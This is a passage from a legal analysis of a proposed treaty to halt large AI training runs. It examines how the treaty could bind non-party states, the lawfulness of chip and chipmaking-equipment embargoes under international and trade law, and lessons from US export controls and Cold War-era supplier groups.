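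Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan will declare that it accepts the treaty's "principles", but accepting only principles would be too vague, since Article 35 of the Vienna Convention requires acceptance of a particular obligation. A useful declaration would name the obligations, above all tracking new chips and limiting sales to other non-parties. Taiwan's disputed status need not be a serious obstacle. The Convention covers only treaties between states, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements between states and other subjects of international law, so Taipei could sign a binding agreement without anyone deciding whether Taiwan is a state.

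A state could be better off in one respect accepting the rules from outside than joining the treaty. An ordinary party to the MIRI draft could not stop the United States and China from changing the rules. If a non-party had accepted the cap of 10^24 FLOP in writing, however, Article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would keep the cap at that figure for that state until it agreed to a change. The coalition's negotiators would presumably insist that the acceptance cover future changes too, which Article 37 allows.

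How the parties obtain an acceptance also matters. Article 52 of the Convention, as reproduced by AALCO, an organization of Asian and African governments, voids a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force. An outsider's written acceptance is also an agreement, so the same rule should apply. If a Protective Action would violate the UN Charter, a government that joined the halt treaty to avoid one could later argue that its consent was invalid. Sanctions and chip embargoes do not raise this problem. Some states at the conference that adopted the Convention wanted Article 52 to cover economic pressure, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.

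### Why no custom forbids large training runs

A practice becomes customary law when states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. Without that belief, it is only habit or courtesy, like the ceremony with which governments receive foreign leaders.

The ICJ applied this test to a state outside the treaty in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by a rule in a 1958 convention that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The Court held, by eleven votes to six, that the rule did not bind West Germany. It looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule especially affected. It drew no conclusion from states that had applied the rule as parties to the convention, since their conduct showed only that they were keeping a promise.

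A state can stay outside a rule of customary law by objecting clearly, publicly and repeatedly while the rule is forming, but it cannot escape a peremptory norm this way. In 1951 the ICJ held that a ten-mile limit on closing lines across bays, even if it were customary law, could not apply to Norway, because Norway had always opposed its use on the Norwegian coast.

A state outside a treaty can accept some of its rules as custom and reject others, as the United States has done with the law of the sea. It has never ratified the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. President Ronald Reagan rejected the convention because of its rules on mining the deep seabed, but in March 1983 he announced that the United States would follow its provisions on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation and overflight. On the same day he claimed a 200-mile exclusive economic zone, which the convention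 allows. The US Navy regularly challenges other countries' maritime claims as contrary to customary law. The United States has never accepted the mining rules, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law. A non-party to a halt treaty could likewise endorse a ban on superintelligence while rejecting inspections and the cap.

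Customary international law does not prohibit large training runs today, because states allow them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and no government is known to have protested that any of them was illegal. The especially affected states are the United States and China, where developers carry out most of the large runs with official encouragement. States also do not believe they have a legal duty to prevent or avoid such runs, as the American rejection of "globalist regulation" shows. A company that voluntarily pauses a run does not help create a custom, because custom comes from what states do and accept as law.

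A halt treaty would not quickly come to bind states that had not joined. Its parties would stop large runs because they had promised to, so under the North Sea reasoning their restraint would be little evidence of a rule that binds anyone else. As more states joined, there would be fewer outsiders whose conduct could supply that evidence, and those outsiders would most likely be states that had objected from the start. The NPT has 191 parties and has been in force for more than 50 years, but it still does not oblige India, Pakistan or Israel to give up nuclear weapons.

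There is only a weak argument that a halt treaty between the most powerful states would bind all others because it serves a general interest. Lawyers have made this argument for treaties that settle the status of a place, such as an international waterway or Antarctica, but the International Law Commission considered a special rule for such treaties in the 1960s and decided against it. The argument is weaker still for a halt treaty, which would regulate buildings inside the territory of the states that had refused it.

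### The duty to prevent serious harm abroad

Customary law would still bind states outside the treaty, and one of its duties might cover dangerous AI. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Courts have developed a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm from such cases. It is a duty of conduct, so a state that used due diligence, meaning its best efforts with all the means available to it, has not breached the duty even if harm occurs.

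The ICJ relied on this duty in its advisory opinion on climate change of July 23, 2025. The opinion was unanimous but is not legally binding, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes in *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. The Court found that the customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), from the research institute IISD, connects this finding to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The Court also gave the treaties some indirect weight against non-parties. A non-party that cooperates as the parties do may be able to use that conduct to show that it is meeting its customary duties, while one that does not cooperate has the full burden of proving that its policies meet them.

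Could the same duty forbid a non-party to permit a dangerous training run? The argument would need four premises:

1. Every state must use due diligence to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states.
2. The duty covers the kind of harm that a dangerous AI system might do.
3. The state knows, or should know, that this particular run carries a serious risk of such harm.
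4. Due diligence then requires the state to forbid the run, because supervising it would not be enough.

The climate opinion makes it hard to dispute that the duty exists and binds outsiders.

Whether the duty covers harm from AI is less certain. The ICJ's opinion concerned harm to the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities also cover harm to people and property, and expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm, but only if the activity causes the harm "through its physical consequences". A training run has no direct physical effect across a border. The damage would come later, from what the system did over computer networks or what someone did with it. If a system killed people abroad by disabling hospitals or designing a pathogen, a court could well find the consequences physical enough, though it would have to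 trace them back through several later decisions. The *Corfu Channel* principle is not limited to physical consequences, but governments disagree about whether it creates a binding duty in cyberspace.

The premise about risk fails for most of the runs that a halt treaty would ban. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. For a disaster on that scale, 10 percent would be far more than the law requires. But the duty applies to a particular activity in a particular state, and a survey about a future technology does not show that any one training run carries that risk. The drafters set their cap below the level at which they expect danger, so they could not tell a court that a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP threatens other countries.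 The case would be stronger against a far larger run, especially if tests of an earlier model had shown dangerous abilities.

Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) attributes the Court's confidence to stronger legal frameworks, scientific consensus and widespread state practice. AI risk has none of these to a comparable degree. Uncertainty would not excuse a government that did nothing, because international tribunals treat precaution as part of due diligence, but it would make it harder to insist on one particular precaution.

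The step from diligence to prohibition is the weakest. The ICJ called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions", as quoted in the law firm A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, but did not find that any state must simply stop emitting. It found that states must take adequate measures, under a standard of diligence that becomes stricter as the threat becomes more serious. According to the United Nations' text of the opinion, the Court measured national plans against a 1.5°C goal that it took from decisions of the Paris Agreement's own parties. A government that licensed a large training run, tested the model at intervals, guarded it well and consulted other states could argue that it had done what diligence requires. The Commission's 2001 articles support that argument, since they allow a state to go ahead after consultations fail if it takes the other states'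 interests into account.

The drafters would reply that no safeguard works against superintelligence, so refusing permission is the only diligent course. If they are right about the facts, the legal conclusion follows fairly easily. But a court would have to accept a claim that divides AI researchers, and it is unlikely to do so while the governments most concerned reject it.

If a court did accept it, the effects would extend well beyond the neighboring states. States owe the duty to protect the climate system to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* explains that a state that has suffered no injury may demand that a breach stop, though it cannot claim reparation for itself. If the same rule applied to AI by analogy, any government could demand an end to a dangerous training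 run before it did any damage. Getting a ruling in time would be difficult. The ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its climate opinion came 28 months after the General Assembly requested it, while a frontier training run takes a few months.

A halt treaty would probably change non-parties' existing duties more by affecting the standard of diligence than by anything it said about non-parties. If nearly every state, including the United States and China, agreed that training runs above a certain size were too dangerous to allow, a non-party would find it much harder to claim that its supervision was adequate. A court might then ask it to justify its policy, as the ICJ did with states outside the climate treaties, although the cap itself would still not bind it.

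### Signatories and states that have left

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is a non-party with one extra duty. Under Article 18, it must refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States made this clear in 2002 with a short letter to the UN about the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A state that has ratified a treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force has the same duty, unless the wait becomes unduly long.

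States would be most tempted to train models between signing a halt treaty and its entry into force. The MIRI draft restricts further training of existing models but not their use, so a signatory would have a reason to finish a large run before the treaty took effect. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would forbid a signatory to create a superintelligence during that period, because doing so would defeat the treaty's purpose. It would be much harder to argue that training one more model of a familiar kind would also defeat it. Article 25 offers a better solution because it lets states agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Signatories could accept the cap from the day they sign, although any of them could end its own participation by announcing that it would not join.

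Under Article 70, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it once the withdrawal takes effect, but the rights, obligations and legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty remain. Article 43 adds that withdrawing does not release a state from duties it would have had anyway, such as the duty to prevent harm abroad. If a state left a halt treaty without handing over 2,000 H100s that it should have given up during its 12 months' notice, the other parties could still hold it responsible. But it would not be breaking the treaty if it bought new chips after it left and trained a model above the cap.

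Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, so parties can agree in advance to duties that outlast their membership. Such duties could bind a state that has left but not one that never joined, because only the former party consented to them. The MIRI draft makes little use of this option. Article XV leaves a former party "subject to Protective Actions" but does not oblige it to stay below the cap after its notice expires. If it did, a later run above the cap would be a breach, and the other parties could respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful.

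Scher and colleagues cite UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn from a treaty. The Security Council imposed them in Resolution 1718 after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. They bound North Korea because it was a member of the UN, whether or not it still had duties under the NPT.

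## Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties

Treaty members can refuse to sell AI chips to a non-party without its consent, and Article VI of the MIRI draft makes refusal their standing policy. The United States has imposed similar restrictions on China since 2022, and its experience is the best evidence of how much refusing to sell can achieve.

### How an order would fare under Article VI

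Suppose that a company in a non-party state orders 5,000 H100s from Nvidia. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues propose, the order would go through these steps:

1. Inspectors would already be following the chips. They would start when factories make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly into servers.
2. Officials would check whether the product is on the controlled list. The draft leaves the list to an annex, but the drafters think AI chips are easy to recognize by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.
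3. The seller's government would give the technical body at least 14 days' notice, and the chips could not move until that body approved.
4. Because the buyer is outside the treaty, the technical body would begin from a presumption of denial. If it approved the sale anyway, either the United States or China could veto it.

If the buyer were in a party state, its government and the seller's would arrange the route and handover with the technical body. The chips would then go on the buyer's register. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could resell its parts without permission, so an owner could not write chips off as scrap and ship them abroad.

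One gap in the text is in Article VI, which says "no Party" may sell or transfer AI chips without authorization, although the sellers are usually companies such as Nvidia and its distributors, not governments. Article IV avoids this problem for training runs by covering "any entity within its jurisdiction", and Article VI needs the same wording.

Resale is a bigger problem. If a party's company passes its chips on, that is a new transfer and needs a new approval. But no article would stop a non-party that received chips, through an exception or through smugglers, from selling them to another non-party. The parties could make approval depend on a written promise not to resell, which would bind the buyer's government because it had consented to it.

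The controlled list also leaves out much of what a data center needs. The draft defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, but Article VI bans sales only of AI chips and chipmaking machines. A party's companies could legally build the cooling system for a non-party's 10,000-chip cluster. High-bandwidth memory probably doesn't count as an AI chip under the draft's definition, because it stores data and does not compute.

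Memory would instead fall under the separate license for other advanced chips, along with phone processors and network switch chips. That license would produce far more applications than the AI chip ban, and the technical body would soon have to issue blanket approvals for ordinary goods. It would do better to put memory and networking chips on the strict list and exempt phone processors.

### Stricter rules for machines, looser rules for renting

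Even between parties, sales of chipmaking machines are not presumed to be approved, because a factory can keep making chips long after an imported chip has worn out. The treaty version accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make approval of each sale depend on the risk that the buyer diverts the machine or leaves the treaty. The later version keeps this test and also requires the consent of the United States and China.

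A production line that is small by industry standards could make roughly 360,000 processors of the H100's size a year. This assumes that the line finishes 1,000 standard silicon wafers a month, that each wafer has room for about 60 processors, and that half of the processors work. The line would also need a supply of memory and a packaging plant. If a party to the treaty imported such a line and then withdrew, an embargo on chips could not stop its supply.

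The draft is most permissive about renting, since a company from a non-party could still rent inspected chips in a party state. There is a good case for allowing this, because outsiders with a lawful source of computing capacity have less reason to pay smugglers, and the parties can switch off a rented cluster much more easily than one in a non-party state.

But a tenant can copy a trained model out of the host country. A company could train a model just below the cap of 10^24 FLOP in a party state, with the inspectors' approval, and then continue training it on its own chips in a non-party state, where the limits of Article IV do not apply. The parties could prevent this by requiring tenants to keep models of that size on the host's servers and use them remotely, but the draft has no such condition.

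### Who could cut off the supply

The AI chip industry is easier to embargo than most because a few companies dominate each stage of production. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them with versions of a single process, which it probably runs at only two or three plants. TSMC also makes around 90 percent of advanced logic chips of every kind. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and the main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. These figures are from 2025.

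If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all refused to sell, a country such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia could buy new AI chips in quantity only from China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Their examples of clusters that the treaty would cover include Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's Ascend chips. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes repeated passes with older machines, which raises costs and limits output.

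The ban therefore depends on China, just as the rest of the treaty does. If China joined, its factories would be inspected, and its customs officers would have to stop chips from leaving for third countries. If it stayed out, it could supply every other non-party with as many chips as it could spare from its own developers.

Suppliers can be deceived even when the supply chain is narrow. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through another company. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, responded with a rule on foundries and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Manufacturers must now presume that an advanced logic chip is meant for data centers unless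 the agency trusts the designer or the manufacturer can show otherwise.

This presumption would suit the treaty's annex because it puts the burden on whoever wants the chip made, but it can hurt friendly outsiders. A further rule in November 2026 left fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel cannot obtain "authorized" status, so they face immediate disruption unless they are already on the approved list.

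### Chips that a non-party already has

A sales ban does nothing about chips already delivered. If each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, as the drafters assume, a non-party that owned 1,000 or 10,000 of them when the treaty came into force could break the cap before the parties first met.

A run on the scale of recent frontier models is much harder. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP it takes 500 times as long.

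| H100s already held | Price of the chips in 2025 | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Under 3 hours | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | $31 billion | 17 minutes | 6 days |

These times are probably too short. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, a run of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, less than a third of the rate Scher and colleagues assume. At DeepSeek's rate, a thousand chips would need more than five weeks to pass the cap, and 10,000 would need about five years for the frontier run.

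The ban's success therefore depends on what the parties want from it. It cannot stop a non-party with a thousand chips from breaking the cap, but it could keep that non-party from ever matching the frontier companies, because its chips would wear out long before a frontier run finished. A non-party with 10,000 chips might or might not finish such a run before its chips wore out. One with 100,000 could finish in two to six months, so the ban would come too late to stop it.

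Owners who cannot replace their chips will keep them running longer than owners who can, so an embargoed stock is likely to outlast the few years the drafters expect a chip to last. The ban would also erode if training outside the treaty kept getting more efficient, even more slowly than in the past. If efficiency kept improving at its historical pace, then after two years ten thousand chips could match today's frontier model in about two months at the drafters' rate.

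The draft offers outsiders nothing for the chips they already own. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments pay domestic owners to hand over small clusters or move them into monitored buildings. The parties could make the same offer to owners abroad. Buying 10,000 H100s at their full 2025 price would cost about $310 million, which is cheap compared with a military operation against the building housing them. The parties could also refuse repairs, spare parts and software support, none of which Article VI mentions.

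### What American chip controls achieved

The United States adopted its first broad controls on advanced chips, chipmaking machines and supercomputers on October 7, 2022. Nvidia then designed versions of its chips for China, such as the H800, with slower links between chips to stay within the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later, and H800 sales to China stopped. By then Chinese companies had already bought many of them, a small-scale example of the stock problem. In late 2024, more than a year after the sales ended, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

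Chinese companies also rented computing capacity abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover capacity that the entity rented in other countries. BIS now maintains that these rentals were always illegal, though few data center operators seem to have understood the rule that way.

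The AI Diffusion Rule shows how hard it is to keep a refusal in place. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025, sorting countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most of the world faced limits, and countries under American arms embargoes were shut out. The rule's worldwide licensing requirement also covered the weights of closed AI models, the internal numbers that a developer keeps secret, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

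The other change concerned China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some advanced chips bound for China, including those in the class of Nvidia's H200. The H200 computes at the same rate as the H100 and has more memory. The rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American users, and requires buyers to screen for unauthorized remote users. The government most committed to the embargo went from refusing such chips to licensing them in a little over three years.

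Article VI would be harder to reverse than an American regulation, because one government could not drop the presumption by itself. But every exporting party would face the same commercial pressure. The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest anyone has come to trying a worldwide chip-licensing system.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the current rule, dated November 16, 2026, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites. If a data center's operator will not provide information about its customers,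 the government presumes that the supplier knew, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The American rule limits a Chinese company to 12 million units of "total processing performance" per data center without a license. An H100 scores 15,840 on this measure of chip speed, so the limit allows about 757 H100s. At the drafters' rate, that many chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in 15 days but would need 21 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting enough chips to train frontier models, and it is far too loose to enforce the treaty's cap.

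The agency regards the five countries newly covered by the rule, including Malaysia and Brazil, as diversion risks. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exports to roughly 40 others already needed licenses. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting colleagues. The rule exempts American companies, but Article VI has no such exemption. If Malaysia did not join the treaty, an American cloud company there could buy chips under the current rule but not under the treaty.

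The American rule goes further than Article VI in covering chips that are already in place. If a foreign data center starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, its operator needs authorization even if the chips arrived years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The threat works because the operator hopes to buy more American chips. It would not work on a non-party that the treaty had already cut off, since that state would have no further chip sales to lose. Parties that wanted to influence how outsiders used their existing chips might do better to keep selling them a few, on conditions.

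Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China, but they give no method, and a range that wide is little better than a guess. That would be 0.5 to 5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Import statistics cannot narrow the range, because a chip imported by Malaysia looks the same in the records whether a Chinese tenant uses it there or a smuggler takes it to China. Investigations have uncovered individual cases but don't provide a total. For example, House Democrats have asked for records on how officials handled a diversion inquiry in Singapore involving Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), but nobody has yet established what happened.

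A sound estimate would subtract the chips inspectors found installed from the chips factories sold, and only something like the treaty's own registers would make that possible. Even the low figure is alarming for a halt, because 100,000 smuggled chips in one place could pass the cap in hours.

The controls did hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. China has between 11 and 15 percent of the world's frontier computing capacity, and its companies would surely have bought more if they could. But the drafters estimated in 2025 that the leading Chinese company was only about six months behind the Americans, and no one can observe how close it would have been without the controls. Although delay was a sensible goal for Washington, a treaty meant to prevent any run above 10^24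 FLOP has to do much more than delay developers.

A halt treaty could still enforce a chip ban better than the United States has done alone. China, where most of the smuggled chips went, would help enforce it. Inspectors would follow each new chip to its destination, while American officials have mostly had to rely on paperwork from sellers and buyers. The remaining non-parties would be smaller than China, with fewer front companies and less money. These are good reasons to expect an embargo on new chips to hold reasonably well against most non-parties, but they do not apply to existing chips.

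### Is it lawful to refuse?

The leading authority on refusing to trade is the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had cut Nicaragua's sugar quota, ended aid and, in May 1985, imposed a complete trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that this economic pressure was unlawful intervention in its affairs. The Court disagreed, holding that a state may end trade whenever it likes unless a treaty or some other specific obligation prevents it.

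But the two countries had concluded a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956, and the Court held that the embargo violated it. The United States relied on the treaty's exception for essential security interests, but the Court rejected this defense because it was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary to protect those interests. A halt treaty's parties would be in a similar position toward any non-party with which they had a trade agreement.

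Most countries, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids export bans and requires equal treatment of members. A member that banned AI chip exports to Brazil but allowed them to Argentina would violate both rules unless an exception applied.

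Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". A WTO panel first interpreted this exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no power to decide the matter because only Russia could judge its own security.

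The panel rejected this argument but ruled for Russia. It held that a panel must decide for itself whether an emergency exists, meaning something like armed conflict, latent armed conflict, or a heightened crisis between states. If one does, the state has wide freedom to define its security interests, as long as it acts in good faith and its measures have some plausible connection to the emergency. The conflict with Ukraine clearly met this standard.

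A chip ban against Brazil probably would not qualify for the security exception in GATT Article XXI, at least at first. The parties would say that superintelligence threatens everyone's survival, but the exception concerns an emergency in relations between states, and the parties might have good relations with Brazil. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that a worldwide surplus of steel was such an emergency. The parties would have a much stronger case against a non-party that was openly defying them by building a frontier cluster. Their case would also be stronger if the Security Council had ordered the embargo, since Article XXI separately protects action under the UN Charter.

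Two other exceptions might apply. One covers goods that supply a military establishment, which would help where a non-party's army was the likely user. The other, in Article XX, allows measures necessary to protect human life, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. To rely on it, the parties would have to sell to a non-party that accepted equivalent inspections and the same cap. Article VI currently has no test for overcoming the presumption of denial, and could easily make acceptance of these terms the test. WTO members could also waive the rules for the treaty, which formally requires the approval of three quarters of them.

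In practice, trade law would not stop the ban. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. When China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, the US government answered that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO disputes. A non-party would more realistically retaliate, for example by withholding minerals that chipmakers need.

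### When one state's rules follow a chip abroad

American export controls also cover some products made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company is subject to American licensing if its makers used certain American software, technology or machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope for advanced chips and, for rented data centers, drops the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small American component.

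Other governments have long objected to the United States controlling sales between foreign companies. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do. When a Taiwanese company sells a Taiwanese chip to a Malaysian buyer, the sale involves neither American territory nor American nationals. American officials answer that anyone who uses American technology accepts the conditions that come with it, and that a state may protect its vital interests against conduct abroad. Few governments accept the first argument as a general principle, because it would treat goods as having a nationality that they keep through every resale.

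An earlier dispute of this kind began in June 1982, when President Reagan extended an embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies working under American licenses. The European Communities protested that this was unlawful, Britain and France ordered companies to fulfil their contracts, and a Dutch court told an American-owned firm in the Netherlands to deliver. Reagan lifted the measures that November. China adopted rules in 2021 to counter foreign laws of this kind. In October 2025 it announced similar controls of its own, covering foreign products that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but suspended them the following month.

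A halt treaty would avoid the objection to American jurisdiction over foreign companies wherever the supplier's own government was a party. The Netherlands would license ASML's exports and South Korea would license SK Hynix's, so nobody would need to apply American law to either company. If one of these governments stayed out, the United States could try to control its supplier through the foreign direct product rule, but China would be reluctant to let a jointly run treaty depend on a kind of American jurisdiction it has condemned for years.

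Contracts would be a less contentious way for the parties to restrict such a supplier. A chip factory relies on the companies that made its machines for spare parts and visits from engineers. Those companies' governments may lawfully refuse that service unless the factory's owner promises not to sell to other non-parties. If Taiwan could not join, such a promise from TSMC would fill the gap that Article VI leaves.

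## Export-control groups as precedent

Exporters of arms, nuclear equipment and missile parts have coordinated their refusals to sell since 1949, and their experience is the best guide outside AI to what a shared chip embargo could achieve. In a supplier group, exporting states agree on limits to what they sell and to whom. Members sell as much as they can to buyers they trust and refuse others or attach conditions, whereas members of a price cartel like OPEC hold back output to raise the price.

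Most supplier groups are not treaties either. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reproduces the history of the Zangger Committee, which began in 1971 as informal meetings of 15 nuclear exporters in Vienna. They agreed that their rules would not be legally binding, and each government told the others that it would apply them through its own export laws. Buyers had no part in this because suppliers can refuse to sell without their consent. Buyers accept the conditions only if they want the goods.

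Article VI of the MIRI draft would bind the exporting states and give a technical body a say in every sale. Among export-control groups, only CoCom, which coordinated the Western embargo on the communist countries, gave its members comparable power over one another's exports.

| Group | Members | Decision rule | What members withhold or withheld | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 at its end: the NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | Any member could block a sale of listed goods | Arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial goods, from the Soviet bloc and China | National licensing, with American pressure on members |
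| Zangger Committee, since 1971 | 39 parties to the NPT | Consensus on the rules | Nuclear goods without inspection, from states outside the NPT | National licensing, with confidential yearly reports |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | 48 governments | Consensus on the rules | Nuclear goods and related industrial goods | National licensing, with shared notices of refusal |
| Australia Group, since 1985 | 42 states and the European Union | Consensus on the rules | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | National licensing, with shared notices of refusal |
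| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | 35 states | Consensus on the rules | Missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and their parts | National licensing, with shared notices of refusal |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 states | Consensus on the rules | Conventional arms and industrial goods with military uses | National licensing, with some shared notices |

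### CoCom and its successors

Officials from CoCom's member states met in Paris and kept lists of controlled goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc or China needed every other member's agreement. American aid was a major reason the others complied. In 1951, while western Europe was still rebuilding, the United States passed a law threatening to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. By 1957 Europe needed the aid less, and Britain dropped CoCom's extra restrictions on trade with China. Most other members soon did the same.

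CoCom's best-known leak relied on false export papers. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Soviet buyer four computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. The papers described simpler machines that the rules allowed, and officials in Tokyo approved the export. The other governments learned of the sale only after an employee of a trading firm involved in it wrote to CoCom in 1985.

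Japan at first accepted Toshiba's denials. The United States pressed the case in 1987, and a Japanese court later gave two executives suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000. Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, though the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. CoCom had no inspectors. Inspectors who followed each machine to its destination, as the MIRI draft proposes for chips, would probably have caught the substitution.

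CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later, with Russia as a member and without CoCom's veto over members' sales. Its control list includes chipmaking machines, but changing the list takes consensus. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian objections have held up many updates, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have adopted their newer chip controls as national measures. The two-member council in the November version of the MIRI draft could stall in the same way.

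The other two groups began as responses to particular weapons. The Australia Group formed after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, some of them made with ingredients from Western companies. Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its guidelines set a strong presumption against exporting such missiles complete, which is the closest precedent for Article VI's presumption of denial.

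### India and the rules it provoked

Nuclear suppliers have the longest experience of selling to states outside a treaty. Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), parties may sell specialized nuclear equipment to a state without recognized nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect the nuclear material involved. The NPT does not list the equipment, so the Zangger Committee wrote a "trigger list" of items whose export requires inspection. A buyer outside the NPT must also agree not to use the material in explosives, and it may resell the goods to another state outside the treaty only under the same inspection. These conditions cover only the goods sold, so a state could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and keep them out of one it built itself.

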